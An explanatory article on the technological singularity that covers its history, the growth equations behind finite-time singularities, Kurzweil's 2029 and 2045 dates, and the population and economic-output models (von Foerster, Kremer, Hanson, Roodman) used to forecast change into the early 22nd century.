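# The technological singularity and its use in forecasting change up to the early 22nd century

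## What a technological singularity is, and what is predicted for the early 22nd century

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technical progress, usually through an intelligence greater than any human's, changes human life beyond recognition. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and science-fiction writers have built on it. People who expect a singularity disagree about its cause and date, and many researchers doubt it will happen.

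Two other prospects usually come up alongside the singularity: machines able to do every human job, and the copying of a human mind to a computer. Neither is a singularity in itself, since machines could take over jobs across many decades while people adjusted, and one copied brain in a laboratory might change little outside it. They are linked to the singularity because they might speed up growth. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the economic and mathematical models in *An overview of models of technological singularity* and concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy mental ability, as they could with AI or an emulated brain. In surveys from 2023 and 2024, specialists gave each prospect a 50% chance of happening by the early 22nd century.

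### The history of the word

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who did much to create game theory and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by shooting up to infinity. Ulam gave no cause or date and did not mention thinking machines. He also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was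 extremely likely almost at once, but it did not come.

Thirty-five years later, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge proposed a cause for the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds more intelligent than human ones, through computers, computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or biology. In the essay, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's, which he read as a remark about ordinary progress. Vinge thought that without superhuman intellect there would be only a glut of technical riches.

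Vinge reasoned by comparison with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. Vinge therefore described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also drew on the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design even better ones.

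Several terms in later writing come from this argument. A superintelligence is an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion, Good's phrase, is a runaway rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. Recursive self-improvement is the process behind it, in which each generation of AI systems does the research that produces a more capable one. This process need not lead to an explosion, because the gains may shrink with each round.

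### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for claims that cannot all be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these claims into three schools in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded, and distinguished each school's modest core claim from its strong one.

- **Accelerating change.** The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. On the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and anyone with the curve can work out fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate.
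- **The event horizon.** Here the core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself, which makes the future different in kind. The strong version, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, is that nobody can foresee anything after that. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue.
- **The intelligence explosion.** Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the ascent produces a superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

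The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose someone extends the law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. A believer in the horizon will object that this means guessing what minds cleverer than the forecaster will choose to do. A believer in the explosion will object that such minds would work at the speed of transistors, so a curve based on the work of human engineers would be far too slow. The horizon and the explosion are also hard to reconcile, because anyone who expects rapid progress towards physical limits already claims to know something about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

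The contradiction concerns only predictions about what happens after the singularity. Forecasters might still use a trend to date the singularity itself, even if they could predict nothing after it. But a person who expects a singularity in the 2040s, and who accepts the strong claim that nothing beyond it can be predicted, cannot consistently date any development to 2125 or any other year in the early 22nd century.

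Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, though he too regarded these three as the main groups. Some of the others are quite different. One is the moment when technical growth is fastest and begins to slow down, and another is an expected crisis caused by growing complexity. Yudkowsky criticized the first of these for offering a definition but no argument about what would follow from it.

### The growth equation

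Most claims about how fast all this could go are claims about one number in a short equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology or of machine ability, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly the level already reached feeds back into further progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through different values of r. With r = 0 there is no feedback, so A rises by the same amount every year. With r between 0 and 1, its growth speeds up but stays slower than exponential.

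When r = 1, growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate and the doubling time are constant, and A never becomes infinite. When r is greater than 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises. This is hyperbolic growth, and its curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

The date follows from adding up small steps. When ability stands at A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA divided by kA^r. Ord sums these times from the starting level A0 all the way to infinity, and for r above 1 the total is finite:

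t* = A0^(1−r) / (k(r−1))

For r = 1 or less the total grows without limit, so no such date exists.

If A starts at 1 and k = 0.1 a year, then with r = 1, A doubles every 6.9 years forever. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and so A doubles infinitely many times in 10 years.

| Years elapsed | A with r = 1 | A with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
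| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

Halfway through, the two columns are close. The date is also very sensitive to r. If r is 1.1 instead of 2 and nothing else changes, t* moves from 10 years to 100, and at r = 1 there is no t*. Predicting a year from such a curve therefore requires knowing the exponent precisely.

Growth can also run into a ceiling. Ord gives the standard form, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling and the subtracted term is negligible at first. This produces a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. With k = 0.1, a starting level of 1 and a ceiling of 100, the curve stays within 2% of the pure exponential for the first ten years. It passes half the ceiling after about 46 years, and growth slows after that. An observer with ten years of data containing ordinary noise could not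 tell which of the two curves was the true one.

Almost nobody expects a literal infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models does, and he reports that Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Sandberg could name only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory concerns the last moments of a collapsing universe. Modellers use the hyperbola because it may fit a stretch of rapid growth better than an exponential does. The year t* then marks the latest time by which something they left out, such as a physical limit, must take over. The technological singularity, by contrast, is a change in human life and requires no infinite quantity. Sandberg thought that using the same word for both had done harm, because it led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

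### All human work, and a copied brain

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers using two definitions of machines that can do all human work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which machines working without human help can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to leave out any advantage that comes simply from being human, as with sitting on a jury.

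The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but only in 2116 for FAOL, even though the two conditions look nearly equivalent, since a job consists of tasks. Of the researchers, 774 answered the FAOL question. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's replies and averaged the curves, so 2116 is the year in which the average passes 50%, not the median answer.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the structure of one brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it on suitable hardware. Unlike a simulation, which only has to match outward results, an emulation must also match the internal process that produces them, at a suitable level of detail. For example,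 a program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with stored information but does not model the electronics.

Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a builder could do this without understanding how a brain produces thought. The builder would need a full inventory of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part changes over time. A connectome, which is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections, provides some of the inventory but none of the rules.

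Mind uploading, or personality uploading, means copying a person's mind to a computer by whole brain emulation. Participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop on which Sandberg and Bostrom based their report set aside the philosophical question of whether the copy would be the same person.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024, that asked by which year an emulation of at least one human would exist. Participants chose from a fixed list of years, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2125. This forecast is for the first emulation of a human brain, and a service that copied people on request could come much later or never.

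### Scenario, prediction and forecast

Writers on the singularity make three kinds of statement about the future, often on the same page. One is a scenario, which describes a way events could unfold. It doesn't need a date or a probability, and no event can refute it. Sandberg and Bostrom's report consists largely of scenarios. They describe which technologies an emulation would require and how one might lead to another, and they stress how speculative much of this is.

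A prediction of the singularity adds a date to the concept. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Later readers can check this prediction if they agree on what counts as greater than human.

A forecast also states a probability and a test of whether the event has happened. A neuroscientist who gave human emulation a 50% chance by 2125 would not be proved wrong if none existed in 2126, because the forecast gave an equal chance that it would not happen by then. The median participant was also uncertain about 2125, giving 2075 as the year for a 10% chance and 2200 as the year for a 90% chance. Observers can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About half of the many events given a 50% chance should occur, for example. Checking this requires a long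 record of settled forecasts, so it cannot be done with a single event a century away.

By this standard, the years 2116 and 2125 are forecasts, since each comes with a probability and a condition. However, the conditions are imprecise. FAOL depends on what people could build, so an observer in 2116 might still see humans staffing hospitals and law courts and have to judge whether machines could have replaced them. For emulation, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues required behaviour that nobody could tell apart from the original's, which leaves open how long an examiner would have to observe it and which behaviour they would have to examine.

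As a partial remedy, Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's suggestion that anyone proposing an untried technology should list the assumptions not yet tested in a laboratory and the experiments that would reduce the doubt. Earlier milestones can also help reduce doubt about a distant date. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could fully take over four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon. The neuroscientists estimated when simpler animals could be emulated, and the median participant gave even odds of an emulated roundworm by 2045, eighty years before the date for an emulated human.

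## The view that technology trends give the date

Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known dates for a singularity. He expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He gets both years by extending a trend in the cost of computing and comparing it with an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used much the same method in the 1980s. The method works only if the trend continues, the brain estimate is roughly right, and human-level ability follows soon after human-level hardware.

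### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology resembles biological evolution because each advance provides tools for making the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, for example. People also put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further. Kurzweil concluded that progress is exponential and that the growth rate itself rises. He estimated that the pace of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the progress made in the 21st century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000.

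His main evidence is the price-performance of computing, meaning the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys after allowing for inflation. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points curved upwards. He estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

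Those machines used five successive technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. In his view, engineers then move to a new technology, so the S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. He thought physical limits on computing would matter within a couple of centuries, but not in this century.

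### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Ord notes, Kurzweil preferred the following equation to the power law kA^r with r above 1, because it never reaches infinity:

dA/dt = kA log A

Under this equation the logarithm of A grows exponentially, which mathematicians call double-exponential growth. Suppose A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every 20 years. A then reaches 100 after 20 years, 10,000 after 40, 100 million after 60 and 10^16 after 80. Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before, but A is finite at every date.

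The two factors could have separate causes. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with log A because people in a larger field benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord finds this plausible but thinks the equation describes a narrow case. If log A is raised to any power above 1, the finite-time singularity returns. If ideas become harder to find, growth could easily become slower than double-exponential.

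In *Appendix L*, the historian Bess makes the common criticism that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil held that all the achievements of the 20th century would take only 20 years at the pace of 2000. Bess supposes that the next century's worth of progress takes 14 years, the one after that 7, and so on. These intervals add up to 28 years, which would mean infinite progress by 2028. But a pace that doubles every ten years gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which do not keep halving. Their total grows without limit, so Kurzweil's claim, though extreme, does not imply infinite progress by 2028 or any other date.

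### From the trend to 2029 and 2045

To compare computers with brains, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He also fitted a double-exponential curve to the 20th-century data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve reaches one brain's worth of computing for $1,000 late in 2023. It reaches the equivalent of ten billion brains in 2049.

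Kurzweil set the date of 2045 in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation. Its main steps are these:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore add about 10^26 calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
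3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new machines then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. Kurzweil judges that the first of these milestones would not expand intelligence enough to count as a singularity, and that the second would.

AI Impacts found no clear reason for the last step. If factories were adding the equivalent of humanity's brainpower every year in the early 2030s, that might already transform society. The year when the excess reaches a billionfold makes some sense as a latest date for disruption, but not as the year of a particular event. The calculation also compares all existing brains with the computing power built in one year, though the total in use would be a better measure. AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference if machines last only a few years.

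The 2029 date also depends on software. Kurzweil expected researchers to develop this software by studying the brain closely enough to copy its methods, helped by scanners whose resolution was doubling every year. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test, in which human judges exchange text messages with a computer and with people and try to identify the computer.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was far lower. In *Mind Children* (1988), he worked out how much computing a program would need to do the retina's job, then scaled that up to the whole brain. This gave about 10^13 calculations per second, and he expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010. In *Robot* (1999), he gave 2040 as the date for human-level AI.

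Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in June 2024. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, confirms that it keeps both of his dates, 2029 and 2045. His account of what happens in 2045 has changed somewhat. The publisher's summary of the sequel describes the singularity as the direct connection of human brains to AI, which would raise intelligence a millionfold, whereas his 2005 calculation concerned a billionfold excess of machine computing. Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) reports that he also expects medicine, perhaps around 2032, to add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes.

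### How far an error would move the dates

Nobody knows how many calculations per second a brain performs, or even whether calculations are the right thing to count. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates differ by a factor of 2,000. In 2001 IBM was building Blue Gene, a supercomputer with a planned speed of 10^15 calculations per second, which would have matched a hundred brains by Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of one brain by Kurzweil's.

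Kurzweil replies that such errors hardly matter on an exponential trend. The number of extra doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the error factor, so if the brain does ten times as much computing as he assumed, computers need only 3.3 more doublings to match it. The table shows the delay for three sizes of error.

| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if computing doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every two years | Delay on Kurzweil's 2001 curve |
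|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20 years | 40 years | 16 years |

He is right about modest errors. If computing doubled every two years, even an error of a factor of a million would delay the 2029 date by only about 40 years, to around 2069.

The dates, especially 2045, are much more sensitive to the doubling time. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys must rise from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. At one doubling a year, the same rise would take 30 years and end in the early 2060s, and at one every two years it would end in the early 2090s. Kurzweil's date therefore requires growth to become much faster than it was in 2000.

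Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. In 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090, then the fastest graphics card for home computers, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 8 × 10^13 standard single-precision operations per second. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, or 1/400 of the 2 × 10^16 he had predicted. The card is faster at the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, but it still falls short by a factor of more than ten. Nanotubes have not replaced silicon either, although manufacturers now stack some chips in layers.

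### Curves that level off, and charts that point to the present

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long and that a logistic curve describes real growth better. Kurzweil had described a "knee" in the exponential curve, where slow growth suddenly turns explosive. Modis replied that on a logistic curve, a quantity at the supposed knee would grow only about another 100-fold.

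His examples included US oil production, which had risen steeply and then levelled off. That example has since come to support Kurzweil, because drillers adopted hydraulic fracturing and production passed its old peak. A new method had started a new S-curve, as Kurzweil's theory requires. But the theory does not guarantee that a successor will be ready when an old technology reaches its limits, or that it will improve as fast. Computing has changed technologies only four times, which is little evidence for a law.

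A true exponential has no knee. Its percentage growth is constant, and where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. If a quantity doubles every year from 2000, its curve seems to turn upwards around 2016 on a chart that ends in 2020. On a chart that ends in 2040, the turn seems to come around 2036, and the years before 2020 look flat. A double exponential's percentage growth does rise, but gradually, and the curve has no natural turning point either.

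A separate dispute concerns Kurzweil's chart of major events since the origin of life. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, as though major changes were arriving ever faster. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, showed that such a chart points to the present no matter when someone draws it.

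Suppose a historian gives more space to recent events and lists ones from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000 years, then 90,000, then 9,000 and so on, and they form a straight line towards today. A historian in the year 1000 with the same habit would have drawn the same line towards the year 1000. So the chart could show a real acceleration, or only that people remember recent events in finer detail.

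Critics also accused Kurzweil of choosing events that fitted his line. He responded by plotting lists from 15 independent sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and found the same general pattern. This is a good answer to that charge but not to Kelly's objection, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same date and could share the same bias towards recent events.

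Modis used lists of this kind to argue against an exponential trend. If the gaps between milestones were shrinking exponentially, several more changes as important as nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure should have followed by the early 21st century, and he saw none. Someone might now count the AI systems of the 2020s as one. But there is no agreed standard for what makes a milestone, so counting them can't settle the question. The computing data are better evidence because they measure a defined quantity, but they cover only one technology.

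### Whether enough hardware brings the ability

Supercomputers passed 10^13 calculations per second, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, well before 2010, yet in 2010 no computer had anything like human general intelligence. His estimate may have been too low. But people also lacked suitable programs, which faster machines alone did not provide.

Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". His forecast also needs the software to be ready at about the same time, and his argument for that is much weaker than his argument about chips. He cites the growth of brain-scanning resolution and of databases, both of which double about once a year. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this into years of software progress or compares it with the pace of hardware. The neuroscientist David Linden objects that Kurzweil confuses collecting biological data with understanding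 it, and that insight grows only steadily even when data grows exponentially. Genetics gives Linden some support, because the cost of reading a genome fell far faster than researchers learned what the genes do.

Developers built today's leading AI systems by training large artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by copying the brain in detail. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar route in 2001, when he predicted that computers would read for themselves by the 2010s and go on to read the world's literature, but he considered brain scanning more compelling.

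This partly supports Kurzweil's reliance on hardware. The networks improved greatly as developers used more computing, so abundant hardware did help people find the software. Much of the extra computing came from companies spending far more money, rather than from cheaper calculations. Kurzweil's 2001 model includes exponentially growing spending as well as falling prices, and the growth in spending turns his ordinary exponential into a double one. But spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so its growth is a poor basis for extending the curve over several decades.

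### The 2029 date in late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 make human-level AI by 2029 look much more plausible than it did in 2005. They converse fluently, write working software and solve mathematical problems that are beyond most experts. How close they are depends on the meaning of "human level". In 2001 Kurzweil included artistic skill, responding appropriately to emotion and moving through the physical world. Robots are still far less capable than people at ordinary physical work, so 2029 is an ambitious date for achieving everything on his list. The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 estimated that machines would not have an even chance of outperforming workers at every task until 2047.

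Some critics think even the narrower hopes are premature. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, the economist Quiggin (2026) republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book and commented that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He identified Moore's law as the key to Kurzweil's case, which was fair to the argument as Kurzweil made it. The objection is weaker when applied to the systems of 2026, because anyone can test their abilities without extending a hardware trend.

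A formal test of the 2029 date began in 2002, when the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by then. The stake is $20,000, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard should the Turing test be*, and the winner's chosen charity receives the money. Kapor argued that human knowledge and culture are so broad that nobody can foresee when, or even if, a machine could fool a judge about them.

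*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules far stricter than those of the usual chatbot contests. In each trial, each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The judges should not know the human participants, who must not use machine intelligence to help them. All four candidates may invent a life story.

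At least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series by 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test*, put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. At the end of October 2025, the forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning the bet. On a related question, about a long Turing test with well-informed judges trying to expose the machine, their median date was May 2029, months before the deadline. No result of the bet had been announced by October 2026. Each session must include at least three trials, but the rules do not state how many the computer has to pass.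 A committee may have to decide, with one member from each side and a third chosen by those two.

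## The view that economic and population growth point to a date

Kurzweil's computing data cover about a century, while estimates of world population and economic output go back thousands of years. Both quantities have tended to grow faster as they became larger, so some other researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to them. The best-known date from such a curve is Friday 13 November 2026.

### The 1960 forecast

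Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with a difference between people and other animals. In most species crowding slows growth, because the animals compete for food. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, therefore let the growth rate rise with population. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and the best fit was this hyperbola:

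N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The number in brackets is the time left, which reaches zero 87% of the way through 2026, on 13 November. The typical population estimate differed from the curve by about 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. They also calculated that, using the evidence of their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

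For 1960 the time left is 66.87 years, which is 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. The formula then gives 2.8 billion people, close to the true figure of about 3 billion. For 2020, with 6.87 years left, it gives 27 billion, when the world had fewer than 8 billion. For early October 2026 it gives more than 1.6 trillion. Li, Gao and colleagues noted that month, in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), that the world population was still finite with the date a month away.

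The choice of a Friday the 13th suggests that von Foerster and colleagues did not literally expect an infinite population. Their warning about growth was serious, though, and they proposed that societies keep population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

### How the population left the curve

The forecast seemed accurate for about thirty years. The table compares the formula with population milestones from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001) and adds a figure for 2020.

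| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The population was above the curve until the early 1990s. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. But the growth rate had already peaked, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and by 2020 it had halved. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to 14% a year by 2020. Anyone who checked only the total would have seen nothing wrong for about 25 years after the growth rate began to fall.

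Growth slowed because people had fewer children as they became richer. The economist David Roodman explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that through most of history, better farming led to more people and hardly changed how well they lived. In the last century or so, families in most countries have become richer and smaller. Von Foerster and colleagues did not include income or what parents want in their equation. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the cut they asked for has happened. Correio do Estado's *Cientistas fazem previsão assustadora sobre o fim do mundo* (2026) reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

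The formula's date moves easily with the current growth rate, because on this curve the number of years left equals 0.99 divided by that rate. A forecaster who applied this rule to the 2.1% growth of 1968 would have predicted an infinite population in 2015. In 2020, when growth was half that, the rule would have given 2114.

A recent re-test suggests that the hyperbola never fitted two full millennia. In *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) calculated growth rates from 206 population figures covering the past 12,000 years, because growth rates reveal changes that a smooth-looking total can hide. If growth is hyperbolic, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date when population would become infinite. They found that this pattern held for about 290 years of the industrial era, pointed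 to 2026, and reversed about six decades ago. Before that era they found long periods of ordinary exponential growth, as well as more than 500 years around the time of the Roman Empire when the population stayed near 200 million. The 206 figures are less evidence than they seem, because the researchers produced them by smoothing scattered estimates from several sources.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

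A curve is more credible if there is a known reason for its shape. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) offered one by combining two assumptions.

The first is that everybody can use an idea at once. If one farmer adopts a better plough, the design is still available to every other farmer. Suppose each person has the same small chance of discovering something useful. Twice as many people then make twice as many discoveries, and the percentage rate of technical progress is proportional to population. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Wherever people have more children when there is more food, better technology increases their numbers and leaves living standards about the same. Together the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself:

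dP/dt = cP²

P is population and c is a constant. This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2. The constants that von Foerster and colleagues fitted correspond to an exponent of 2.01, so Kremer's economic reasoning led to almost exactly the same curve.

Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years, part of which DeLong (1998) lists in *Estimating World GDP*. The figures imply average growth of 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000, 0.09% from 1000 to 1500, 0.21% from 1500 to 1750 and 0.51% from 1750 to 1850. Growth sped up as the population rose, as the idea predicts. But growth was about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC, almost three times as fast as in the next thousand, when there were more people. The rule therefore describes a tendency over very long periods, with exceptions that can last a millennium.

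Kremer's second test compared societies that had no contact. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. Kremer expected the regions that started with more people to make faster progress, and they did. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities, then Australia, then Tasmania. This evidence is better than a fitted curve because it compares separate histories. But there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

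Kremer's model allows for people to stop having more children once their incomes are high enough. Population growth then stops accelerating, so he did not predict an infinite population. This slowdown began after the 1960s. Growth in economic output has slowed much less, and those who still expect an explosion now mostly expect it in output.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The economist Hanson (2000) interpreted the same long acceleration as a few separate periods, or modes, in which the world economy grew exponentially. He puts the doubling time at roughly 250,000 years for hunting and gathering, 900 years for farming, and 15 years for the industrial era. Each transition was quick compared with the doubling time of the previous mode.

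Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. Hanson asked what a third jump of similar size would do. The economy now doubles every 15 years, and it would double every three months if growth became 60 times faster, or about every three weeks if it became 280 times faster. He considers machine intelligence the most likely cause of such a jump.

Unlike the hyperbola, this version does not lead to infinity, and it allows for the fairly steady growth of recent decades. But it is much weaker as a forecast. There have been only two jumps, one almost five times as large as the other, and they cannot show that there must be a third or when it will come. The earliest doubling time is also very uncertain. DeLong had only three population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC, and Hanson replaced them with more recent ones.

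### Dates around 2050

Johansen and Sornette, two geophysicists who also studied stock-market crashes, fitted curves to population, world output and share prices. They concluded that all three pointed to 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted the date as marking an abrupt change in how population and the economy behave.

The date is much less certain than that margin suggests. Johansen and Sornette explain that the data contain so few points and fluctuate so much that many different curves fit almost equally well. When they let the computer choose the date freely, it chose 2078 from the population data, 2068 from the Dow Jones share index and 2067 from the S&P index. They reached 2052 after adding waves that become shorter as the date approaches. The waves made the curve fit more closely, but adding adjustable terms nearly always does.

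They also noticed that population growth had peaked around 1970, about eighty years earlier than their theory predicted, and interpreted the slowdown as a sign that the change had already begun. But if both faster and slower growth support the theory, growth figures can hardly be evidence against it.

Roodman's study is the most careful of the group. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thinks output measures the capacity for innovation better than population does. His series starts in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total at 1990 prices. It ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

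A simple example illustrates Roodman's economic argument. An economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else used in production, such as workers and machines. Output is the two multiplied together, so it starts at 1. Over a generation, people invest enough to add one unit to each, and output becomes 2 × 2 = 4. Four times the output pays for four times the investment, so each rises from 2 to 6 and output becomes 36. In the next generation, each reaches 42 and output is 1,764. Economists usually avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. Roodman objects that richer societies spend more on research.

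Real history is less smooth, with plagues, wars and inventions that arrive early or late. Roodman therefore built random shocks into his model, estimated its constants from the data and used it to simulate 10,000 possible histories. In simulations that start from 2019, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. The May 2026 version of Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), still gives a median of 2047.

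In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That is not the real probability because, as Roodman states, the calculation covers random events and imprecise constants but not the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

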